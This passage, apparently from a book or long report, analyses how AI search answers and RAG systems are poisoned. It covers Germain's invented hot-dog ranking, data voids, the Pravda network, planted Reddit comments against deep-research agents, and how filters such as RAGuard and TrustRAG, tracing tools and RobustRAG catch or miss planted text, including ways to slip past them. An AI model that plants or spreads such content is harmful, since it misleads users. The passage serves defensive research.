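Germain described the test in a BBC article, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI - and it only took 20 minutes*. He had written a post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. The post ranked him first, for eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that doesn't exist. The other names belonged to invented reporters and to real ones who had given permission. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that within 24 hours the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the page almost word for word, and that ChatGPT had repeated the claim too. Only Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

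Developers take months to train a model, so a day-old page can only have reached these answers through a live search. Futurism similarly explains that the trick targets questions a model can't answer from its training data, so the model searches the web.

Claude's result is harder to interpret. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. Claude may also not have searched the web for this question. A test with one page on one subject can't show which of these happened, so it can't be used to rank the four systems.

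The test also doesn't give a success rate. Germain tried only one page, and he didn't compare his results with those for a similar page on a subject that other sites cover. He also chose an easy target. Gizmodo notes that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line, so no other page was competing for it.

Germain's test also worked with a second page, about invented traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. The host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" while interviewing Germain, and the AI Overview named two of the invented officers and described their routines. By then, the BBC article had appeared and Google had told Germain that it was working on the problem.

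Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to repeat the hot-dog test by publishing a page that put herself first, but the system she tested still named Germain as champion. (Germain couldn't remember whether it was Google or ChatGPT.) He thinks his claim had more support by then because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, his page succeeded partly because it came first.

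The answers changed after the publicity. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview answered that none was known for competitive eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions, then, when pressed, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. These corrections may be due as much to the new articles about the hoax as to any change in the systems, since a search could now find pages reporting that the contest was invented.

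### Questions that nobody has answered

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for a search that returns few or no reliable results. A search engine ranks whatever pages exist, so in a data void almost any page that matches the question ranks first. Germain's page did not have to outscore genuine text, as PoisonedRAG's planted passages did. No page gave the correct answer, that the contest had never taken place, because people don't publish denials of events they haven't heard of.

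A data void can produce a false answer without an attacker. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews, one recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because the search had found an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another advised eating at least one small rock a day. Few serious writers had addressed either topic.

Some voids last only a few hours or days, when a false claim is already circulating but the correction is not yet online. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began putting neutrally worded questions to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before it published each fact check. The systems made multiple errors, such as wrongly saying that pictures came from Iran or Israel.

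Germain applies the same reasoning in his advice to users. He expects AI to be good at explaining Plato's main ideas, because many sources agree on them, and much less reliable on product recommendations, local businesses and the news. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but users can't easily tell whether a subject is well covered, because the answer reads just as fluently when sources are scarce.

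### The Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether data voids also explain a much larger case, the Pravda network. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. It put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracts few human readers. Some researchers therefore suspect that its operators are publishing for AI systems, a practice known as "LLM grooming".

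In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. A smaller study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It was published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in August 2025.

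| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that cited the network | 12% (56 of 450) | 8% |

The studies disagree much more about how often chatbots repeated false claims than about how often they cited the network. Alyukov and colleagues found that when chatbots in their study cited a Pravda page, they were usually rejecting it. The citations were concentrated in questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered, so the researchers attribute them to information gaps.

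The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the rest. NewsGuard tested claims it knew the network had promoted, and some were obscure enough for the network to supply much of what a search could find. In a third of the questions, the tester posed as a propagandist. A chatbot that helps a propagandist has failed, but this doesn't show that it would mislead an ordinary reader. NewsGuard's 33% is best read as the result of a stress test, and neither figure estimates how often people receive Russian propaganda in everyday use.

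A test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Wired reported in October 2025, supports the idea that a question's wording affects which sources chatbots cite. The institute asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. Just over a tenth of the answers to neutral questions cited sources linked to the Russian state, compared with about a quarter of the answers to questions that asked for help with a pro-Russian message.

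Information gaps and manipulation can go together, although Alyukov and colleagues present them as alternatives. A publisher that puts out millions of articles on every available subject will fill many gaps, whether or not it knows where they are. Aim Labs' sprayed email also relied on covering many subjects. Alyukov and colleagues' study is good evidence that the network hasn't broadly corrupted chatbots' answers, but weaker evidence that it isn't trying to or that it never succeeds on narrow questions.

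### Search results or training data

"Grooming" usually means getting text into a model's training data. That would be a different problem from retrieval, with different remedies.

| | Live retrieval | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| When a new page can take effect | within a day | when the developer next trains a model |
| What the publisher needs | one page that ranks well for the question | probably many copies, to have much influence |
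| How the provider can undo it | drop the page from the search | filter the data and train again |

An answer that links to a Pravda article almost certainly found it through live search, so the 56 linked answers in NewsGuard's audit are evidence about retrieval. An answer that repeats a claim without a link could come from live search or from training, since the false claims also circulated outside the network. To separate the two, an auditor would have to ask the same model the same questions with web search on and off. The headline rates from both studies combine the two effects, so they can't show that the network has changed what any model learned in training.

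### One comment on a busy page

Questions that are well covered online may be vulnerable too, not just data voids. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a Cornell Tech preprint, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested questions with plenty of honest search results, such as where to find the best Mexican food near Austin. Their attacker adds a sentence to a page that search engines already rank highly, such as a Reddit thread, instead of publishing a new page.

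They studied deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. The attacker can't predict those searches, but they keep leading to the same pages. For a page u and a set Q of related questions, Zhang and colleagues define its recurrence as

ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[ u ∈ R(q) ]

where R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q. A recurrence of 0.5 means that half of the questions lead to the page. The researchers ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through three open-source agents: Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Pages that any user can add to made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses retrieved, and more than half of those were on Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, every agent retrieved some such page for two or more questions.

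For each agent and topic, the researchers took the page that came up most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. They changed only the copy that the agent received, so no false text went onto the web. The agent normally saw only the extract shown in search results, which was about 25 words long.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the altered page came up | 61% | 76% | 57% |
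| Reports naming the invented product, when it came up | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Reports naming it, out of all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The often quoted range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle row, which excludes runs where the agent never retrieved the page. The last row is closer to what an attacker could expect. Even that may be somewhat high, because the researchers chose each page using the same questions they then tested, while a real attacker would have to guess from similar ones.

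When the agents received whole Reddit threads, a planted text of about 130 words made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. The agents still named the invented product in 30% to 53% of the runs where they retrieved the planted text, so the honest text on the same page weakened the attack but did not stop it.

How often the invented content got into the reports depended a good deal on the subject. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports for which the page came up, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the chosen page never came up, apparently because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results. An attacker has fewer editable pages to use where authoritative sources rank well.

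Other supplements were more exposed. After an early version of the paper appeared, the moderators of a Reddit supplements forum said people were already posting text there to influence AI answers. In response, the researchers tested 460 questions adapted from such forums, many about substances that US regulators haven't approved. Co-STORM recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

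All of these reports came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be less likely to repeat a name that appears only once. The researchers didn't test whether moderators would remove the comments or how long a search engine would take to pick them up. For the commercial agents, they could examine only the citations. Pages that users can add to made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research, compared with three of the 748 citations from OpenAI's agent. These figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

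### Why the source is a hard place to stop it

An agent could refuse to use any site where the public can write. Zhang and colleagues report that this blocks the attack but makes the reports worse, although Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 without these sites. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since people often use forums to find out how a product held up, but there is little evidence of a serious loss of quality. A stronger objection is that a list of blocked sites would miss smaller forums and ordinary websites that an attacker had broken into.

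Another option is to have a language model check each search result before the agent uses it. The researchers estimated that checking everything would take 33% to 61% more model calls, but they did not estimate how many planted sentences the check would catch. They also tried to detect planted text by how predictable its wording was, but this failed because the planted text read more smoothly than real users' comments.

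Checking the finished report also seems unlikely to reveal the attack. Reports that contained the invented product were very similar to clean reports on the same question, more so than clean reports on different questions within a topic were to one another. That comparison makes the attack look harder to detect than it may be, because two reports on the same question should be alike anyway. In practice, though, a user with a poisoned report has no clean copy to compare it with.

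### Google's rule on AI answers

In May 2026 Google extended its definition of search spam to cover AI answers. The earlier definition covered content designed to deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "in order to rank highly". The new one covers "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", and gives "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. A page that ranks low in the results can therefore break the rule by manipulating the AI answer above them.

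Google presented this as a clarification. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "the spam policies apply to all of Google Search, including generative AI responses". Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. The penalties are unchanged, and a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

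Such penalties suit a company that fills its own site with spam, but they are of little use against a comment planted on someone else's site. If Google demoted Reddit because of one planted sentence, it would punish Reddit and thousands of honest contributors, while the product's seller might have no site in the results. The policy lists forum comments stuffed with links as spam, but a sentence that only names a product contains no link. Google can ignore an individual comment, but it first has to recognise it as planted, and an invented recommendation looks much like a real one.

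Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* connects the rule with the Cornell Tech paper and reports that Google hasn't said how it will enforce this part of the policy, and that nobody knows how Google distinguishes an earned mention from an engineered one. John Mueller of Google partly answered the second question in October, when he said that "best of" lists aren't inherently spam but that relying on thousands of them is risky, because search systems eventually learn to recognise such tricks (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). This is reasonable for a tactic that thousands of sites copy, but a page written once for one obscure question may never form a pattern that such a system could learn.

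### Companies that rank themselves first

The self-published "best of" list is the commercial version of Germain's page. A company publishes an article on, say, the best survey software and ranks itself first. Search consultant Lily Ray says in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026) that these lists worked because they filled a "content void". Until recently, few companies were willing to show human readers anything so openly biased, so the lists had little competition in searches for the best product in a category. Ray told Germain about the practice, so her research and his test are not entirely independent.

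To test whether the lists still worked, Ray collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 searches for the best business software of various kinds on three dates between April and June 2026. She used data from the analytics company Ahrefs and had Claude extract the answers. The answers cited 323 self-promotional lists, but 224 of them (69%) came from companies that the answers didn't recommend. For project management software, Google cited lists by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi but recommended Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion.

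In October Ray published new figures, which Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Citations of such lists in AI Overviews had fallen by 38%. The companies were missing from the recommendations in 83% of the answers that cited their lists, again based on 100 business software searches. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 69% Ray found in June, because the June figure is a share of cited lists and the October one is a share of answers.

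Ray believes that Google has deliberately separated the pages it cites from the companies it recommends. The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. Her data start in April 2026, so they can't show that Google used to recommend these companies more often. An answer also has room for only a few names, and well-known companies would probably take most of the places under any policy, since Pfrommer and colleagues found a preference for familiar brands. Her suggestion that a list acts as a vote for the competitors it names is also uncertain, because many other sites recommend those competitors too.

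Ray acknowledges part of this and notes that only Google knows the cause. She also has a commercial interest, since she advises companies that Google has demoted. Her numbers cover one type of product on one search service, and other services may differ. In a March 2026 analysis of 232,000 citations, Peec AI put the average for self-promotional lists at 3.6% in ChatGPT, about a third of its figures for Google's AI Mode and Perplexity.

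If Ray is right, Google now gives less weight to what a company says about itself and more to what others say about it. That makes a page like Germain's less useful for selling software, though it would still work where nobody else has written about the subject. The change also gives companies a stronger reason to plant praise that seems to come from somebody else. Ray found that AI Overviews increasingly cite Reddit for searches containing the word "best", and the Cornell Tech attacker would leave a comment in a Reddit thread.

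## Filters that try to detect poisoned passages

A search company has to recognise a planted comment before it can ignore it, and anyone who runs a RAG system has the same problem. Researchers have built many filters that examine the retrieved passages and remove suspicious ones before the model receives the prompt, so a filter has to check only a few dozen texts per question instead of the whole corpus. A filter's miss rate is the share of poisoned passages it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless passages it blocks.

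Each filter relies on some difference between planted and honest text, but honest text can often have the same feature.

| Signal | Assumption | Honest text that may look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable wording | Planted text reads unnaturally | Tables, part numbers, program code |
| Closeness to the question | The attacker copies the question to get retrieved | An entry on a page of frequently asked questions |
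| Near-identical passages | The attacker plants several versions of one claim | A press release that many sites reprint |
| Contradiction | A false claim conflicts with other passages or with the model's training | A correction or a change of policy |
| Activity inside the model | The model processes misleading text differently | Hard to say, because people can't read this signal directly |

### Odd wording and copied questions

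A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so it can also measure how surprising a text is. Researchers call this measure perplexity. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, score a passage R as

f(R) = −(1/|R|) × Σ log p(rᵢ | the words before rᵢ)

where |R| is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave to word rᵢ. (Strictly, this is the logarithm of perplexity, which puts passages in the same order.) If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 10, the score would be 2.3. At 1 in 1,000 it would be 6.9.

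Perplexity filters are suited to detecting gibberish, such as Zhong and colleagues' optimised passages, but work poorly on PoisonedRAG's fluent false passages. When Cheng and colleagues scored whole passages by perplexity on Natural Questions, the filter missed 41% of PoisonedRAG's passages and blocked 70% of the legitimate ones.

Cheng and colleagues' own filter, RAGuard, splits each passage in two, because the halves may read very differently if an attacker has joined two texts. It removes a passage if the halves differ unusually in perplexity, if either half is very improbable, or if the passage is unusually close to the question. Each limit is set to cut off the most extreme 2.5% of a random sample of 1,000 passages from the corpus. RAGuard also retrieves 15 passages instead of five, so that more clean ones remain after filtering. Cheng and colleagues report that, on Natural Questions,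 it missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's passages and blocked 2.8% of the clean ones.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) looks for the copied question more directly, by comparing the question's words and phrases with the first 20 tokens of each passage. Combined with a clustering step, this check cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO, and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA. When the attacker reworded the question instead of repeating it, the overlap check flagged almost nothing. A third check, which asks a language model about each passage, then reduced the success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

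### Groups, contradictions and activations

PoisonedRAG usually plants five passages that make the same false claim. *TrustRAG* (2025) presents a filter that groups the retrieved passages with k-means and removes groups of very similar ones. A second stage resolves conflicts among the rest. The clustering works best when a large share of the passages is poisoned. In a test on Natural Questions without the second stage, the attack succeeded 6% of the time when every passage was poisoned and 50% of the time when only 20% were. An attack that plants a single passage, such as CorruptRAG, can avoid the clustering step because the passage has no near-copies to be grouped with.

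Filters that look for contradictions can catch a single false passage if they have something reliable to compare it with. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a filter that first removes a passage only if a clustering test and a test of its meaning both flag it, which limits the loss of legitimate text. A language model then discards any remaining passages it judges poisoned, conflicting or irrelevant. In TRIS, the model first answers the question from memory and then compares each passage with that answer. This should help with public facts but not private ones.

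Bin Munir and colleagues' filter keeps a contradictory passage if it contains evidence of a legitimate update. Without this exception, the filter would delete real corrections, such as a notice that a shop's return period had changed. But CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both imitate such updates, so the exception probably lets some of their passages through.

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, detect poisoned answers using the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the prompt. They collect activations from the prompt's last token, both when the model answers correctly from honest passages and when it gives the attacker's answer from poisoned ones. They then train a small network to place similar cases close together, and give each new answer the label of its nearest known example. On Natural Questions, with five models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the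 method caught 98% to 99% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct ones.

RevPRAG flags an answer rather than a passage, so the operator doesn't learn which document to delete. It also needs the model's activations, which a company using a commercial model over the internet usually can't get. More fundamentally, the small network might be detecting repetition of the question rather than anything to do with false claims. The last token's activations depend on the whole prompt, and a prompt filled with PoisonedRAG passages may repeat the question five times.

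### The question in front of every passage

The same doubt applies to many filters. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, which also makes the passage easy to spot. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, an unreviewed preprint from October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym examined how researchers had built the poisoned passages in 21 published evaluations of defences.

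| Poisoned passages in the evaluation | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Verifiably contained the target question | 8 |
| Had a different giveaway, in their length or repetition | 5 |
| Contained neither | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from what the researchers published | 6 |

TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG and TRIS are among the eight, and RAGuard and RevPRAG are among the six. In one of the evaluations with a different giveaway, planted passages had 119 to 162 words and clean ones always had 100, so word count separated them almost perfectly.

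Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the copied question matters. They took the passages that PoisonedRAG's researchers had released for Natural Questions and removed the question from the front of each, changing nothing else. In a corpus of 24,295 documents, the retriever returned 99% of the full passages for their target questions and 93% of the shortened ones. Leaving the question out therefore makes an attacker's passages only slightly less likely to be retrieved, at least in a corpus of that size.

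| Filter | Missed, question in front | Missed, question deleted | Honest passages blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple check for the question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |

In the first row, a crude check for the question's words caught every planted passage and blocked few legitimate ones, doing better than RAGuard on both counts. A filter can therefore do very well on this popular test without being able to recognise a false claim.

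TrustRAG and RAGDefender, another filter that looks for groups of similar passages, held up much better. Kumar and Sahaym also ran the code that the two teams had released, giving each filter five planted and five honest passages per question. With the copied question deleted, TrustRAG still removed 98.0% of the planted passages, down from 99.6%, and RAGDefender removed 83.0%, down from 88.4%. Both filters rely on the similarity of the five planted passages, which deleting the question does not change. The results are therefore good evidence that the filters work against an attacker who plants several similar passages, but they don't show much about how the filters would handle a single planted passage.

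The tests of the released code also show that removing poisoned passages does not always restore the correct answer. When the planted passages began with the question, they filled all five of the retriever's results for 86 of 100 questions. TrustRAG then removed everything for 84 questions, leaving the model with no sources. The attacker failed to plant the false answer but still kept the genuine passages out of the prompt. Starting with a larger set of passages, as RAGuard does, is a sensible response.

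### Ranking well and deciding badly

Many filters give each passage a suspicion score and block those above a threshold. A common summary of such scores is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means every poisoned passage scores above every honest one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether the threshold is well chosen.

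Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.50. These scores are invented.

| Passages | Scores | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest passages | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | | |
| Four planted passages | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 1.00 | none |
| The same four, rewritten | 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.95 | all four |

The rewritten passage scores higher than the honest one in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.95. Yet the filter lets all four rewritten passages through. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 would catch three of them without blocking any honest text. To catch the fourth, the threshold would have to fall below 0.25, and the filter would block one of the five honest passages. The operator can't choose between these settings without knowing how the rewritten passages score, and an attacker has no reason to supply examples in advance.

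Kumar and Sahaym found such a failure in their own filter. In a collection of medical abstracts, they padded short planted passages with shuffled words to match the length of the genuine ones. The filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but at its usual threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. With a threshold that blocked 5% of genuine passages, it would have missed 32.1%. The filter had learned to treat short length as a sign of poisoning, so padding made the planted passages harder to detect.

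RAGuard failed differently, because deleting the question also worsened the order of its scores. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so no threshold could have restored its earlier performance. Only one of the 21 evaluations reported a ranking measure such as AUROC, so a misleading AUROC is not yet a common fault in this research.

Missing false-positive rates are much more common. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave none for the threshold the filter would use in practice. Without that number, a low miss rate means little, since a filter could achieve it by blocking every passage. *GuardRAG* (2026), which describes a more recent filter, does report false positives. The filter removed all of PoisonedRAG's passages on two question sets and at most 10% of honest passages in any test. Even a 10% rate could matter in use, because a filter that blocked honest passages independently at that rate would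 remove at least one of the five in a prompt about 41% of the time. The loss is most harmful when the filter flags passages that closely match the question, because it is then most likely to block the honest passage that best answers it.

### How far to trust the new test

Kumar and Sahaym's main result is convincing because they changed only one thing and used passages written for PoisonedRAG. The exact size of RAGuard's failure is less certain because Kumar and Sahaym found no released code and rebuilt RAGuard from its description. Their version missed 19.1% of the planted passages even with the question in front, while Cheng and colleagues reported 3.8%.

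The two tests also used different versions of the attack. Cheng and colleagues focused on the white-box attack, whose jumbled wording a perplexity test can detect, while Kumar and Sahaym used the black-box version. The description of RAGuard is also unclear about how its limit for closeness is set. If the limit came from random passages, RAGuard would block nearly everything a search returned, since search results are far closer to the question than random text is. Kumar and Sahaym set the limit from retrieved unpoisoned passages instead, which is a reasonable fix but may not match the original.

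Rebuilding other people's filters can easily go wrong. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym reported that a filter called DRS blocked most honest documents, but they later traced this to a mistake in their own reimplementation. Their tests are also small, with 40 questions per corpus and at most about 34,000 documents in each. Kumar co-wrote a competing defence, also called RAGuard, though the survey lists that work among the evaluations that lack a false-positive rate.

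The share of honest passages that TrustRAG blocks can depend heavily on the test set-up. Cheng and colleagues found that it blocked 55% of them on Natural Questions during an attack, while Kumar and Sahaym found 12% to 15% with ten passages per question. An operator has to test a filter on the company's own documents to learn how many honest passages it would remove.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

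Sometimes an operator learns of an attack only when a user reports a wrong answer. Removing the retrieved passages one at a time can reveal a single blocker document, but it may fail against PoisonedRAG. If all five passages make the same false claim, the model still repeats it after any one of them is removed. The operator has to search for passages that support the false answer instead.

RAGForensics, a 2025 tool, automates this search by asking a language model about the passages. It requires a user or system that already doubts the answer, and the false answer to look for must be known, according to *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). RAGOrigin, which some of the same researchers developed, also tries to identify the texts responsible for a wrong answer.

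After finding the passage behind a false claim, an operator can look for other documents from the same account if the system records who added each one. If it also records which passages went into each prompt, the operator can find other users who received the claim and correct what they were told. These records have to include the text as it was at the time, because an attacker may edit or delete a document soon after it has affected an answer. Tracing works less well for a slanted summary, which may contain no false statement to search for.

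Tests of tracing tools can contain the same giveaway as tests of filters. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question in all 500 planted passages in RAGOrigin's test data and in none of the 9,500 clean ones. RAGForensics was also tested on passages that contained the question. The tools may not rely on the question, but these results don't show how well they would trace passages without it.

Chen and colleagues propose a method called TRACE, which can find the false answer without knowing it beforehand. It measures how strongly each token in the retrieved passages influences the model:

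1. TRACE takes the phrase "Yes, the answer is:" and calculates how much a small change to each token would alter the model's probability of writing it.
2. It keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage, apart from punctuation, common words and words from the question.
3. It looks for words or phrases that recur across several passages.
4. It repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of the opening words, and raises an alert if influential tokens again recur.

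The phrase that survives is often the attacker's answer. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE identified at least part of that answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and in more than 70% on HotpotQA. With Llama 3.1, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, while the researchers' version of RAGForensics took about 9 seconds. Like RevPRAG, TRACE needs access to the model's internals.

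However, TRACE detects agreement among passages, and honest sources often agree too. At a balanced setting, it caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three honest passages supported the right answer, though there were only 17 such questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE isn't meant for attacks that plant a single passage, because there is no repeated answer to find.

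They warn that false alarms will outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. If a system received 10,000 questions and attackers had targeted ten of them, TRACE at the balanced setting would raise about nine correct alerts and 1,315 false ones. The same error rates are much more manageable when TRACE checks only answers that users have complained about. If planted passages caused 200 of 1,000 reported answers, TRACE would raise about 176 correct alerts and 105 false ones, few enough for a person to check.

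## RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG: answers that tolerate a few false passages

A filter can remove only the planted passages it recognises. Another defence accepts that some will reach the model and limits how much each one can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate.

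In an ordinary RAG prompt, a planted passage can influence how the model treats the others. CorruptRAG's passages call the correct answer outdated, and Eve's sales report claimed to override every other report. If the model reads each passage in a separate prompt, such text has no other passages to override, and only one of the many answers is wrong. InceptionRAG's split falsehood should also fail, because the model never reads the two halves together. This protection follows from RobustRAG's design, though its tests don't include these attacks.

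### A vote among ten passages

For a multiple-choice question, the system can combine the answers by a simple vote. Suppose seven of ten passages support the right answer, two support the same wrong one, and one supports neither. In the worst case, each planted passage replaces a vote for the right answer with a vote for the wrong one.

| Planted passages | Right votes | Wrong votes | Neither | Winner |
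|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | wrong |

Each planted passage narrows the lead by up to two votes, so the right answer is safe from p planted passages as long as

right votes − wrong votes > 2p

Here the lead is 5, which is more than 4 but less than 6, so two planted passages can't reverse the result, whatever they contain, but three can.

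This worst case assumes that the attacker can choose which passages to replace, for example by editing existing pages. An attacker who can only add new pages pushes out the lowest-ranked results. If those were the three passages that didn't support the right answer, the three planted passages would lose by seven votes to three.

### Combining answers written in free text

A simple vote doesn't work for open questions, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways around this. The simpler one, keyword aggregation, has four steps:

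1. The model answers from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. A program extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer. It counts each one only once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word.
3. The program discards words that appear in too few answers.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining words, listed in alphabetical order, without reading any passages.

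The threshold in the third step is

μ = min(α × n, β)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and α and β are settings. With α at 0.3 and β at 3, a word needs to appear in three of nine answers. If only three passages produced an answer, the threshold falls to 0.9, and a word from a single planted passage survives.

Decoding aggregation combines the answers as the model writes them. For each passage, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the system adds up these probabilities across passages. Suppose four genuine passages give "Everest" a total of 3.0 and "Fuji" 0.2. A planted passage can add at most 1 to the total for "Fuji", because no probability can exceed 1, so that total reaches only 1.2. The system writes "Everest" and repeats the process for the next token.

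If the two leading tokens are too close, the system can use the token the model would have written without any passages. Xiang and colleagues used this option for biographies, where the model can often guess the next word from the sentence so far, but not for short answers. Decoding aggregation needs the model's probabilities at every step, and the researchers didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because it would have taken too many requests to OpenAI's service.

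### What the certificate guarantees

Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't show how well it would work against a stronger attack. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate a certificate, a proof that the answer to a particular question stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages.

In keyword aggregation, some words appear in enough answers from unpoisoned passages that they are kept whatever the attacker does, while others appear in so few that the attacker can't get them kept. The attacker can change only whether the words in between are kept, so a program tries every combination of those, has the model answer from each, and certifies the question if every answer is correct. If there are too many combinations to check, the program counts the question as uncertified.

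The table gives results for 100 questions about current events from the RealtimeQA dataset, with ten passages per question. In the attack, one passage contained a command to give a false answer. The certified figures also allow for one planted passage.

| Model and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Ordinary RAG, attacked | RobustRAG, attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
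| Mistral 7B, keywords | 69% | 71% | 5% | 72% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B, decoding | 69% | 62% | 5% | 57% | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 61% | 64% | 1% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B, decoding | 61% | 61% | 1% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 65% | 56% | 10% | 53% | 38% |

The attack succeeded on 66% to 97% of questions against ordinary RAG and on 5% to 15% against RobustRAG. Most of the remaining successes probably came from questions that few unpoisoned passages answered.

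A certified accuracy of 38% means that the system provably answers 38% of the questions correctly, whatever text the planted passage contains. The system got some of the other 62% wrong even without an attack. The rest lack a proof, so an attacker might or might not be able to change those answers. Against the best possible attacker, accuracy would be somewhere between the certified figure and the measured one.

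The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the user's question, but only if the attacker controls no more than a fixed number of passages. The figures above also assume that the attacker only adds passages. If the attacker can replace any one passage, certified accuracy for Mistral with keyword aggregation falls from 38% to 28%. On Natural Questions with decoding aggregation, it falls from 29% to 13%.

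The certificate measures how robust the system is on a test set. An operator can't use it to check live answers, because calculating it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest. The test counts a reply as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so a reply that named both Everest and Fuji would pass.

Longer answers lose more quality. A language model scored biographies written by Mistral at 78 out of 100 with ordinary RAG, 71 with the version of decoding aggregation tuned for quality, and 65 with keyword aggregation, which reduces each passage to a few phrases. Some of the certified scores for biographies are estimated from a sample of the possible answers rather than proven.

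RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. With ten passages it runs ten prompts, but each prompt is short, so it isn't ten times slower.

### Search rank and a graph of contradictions

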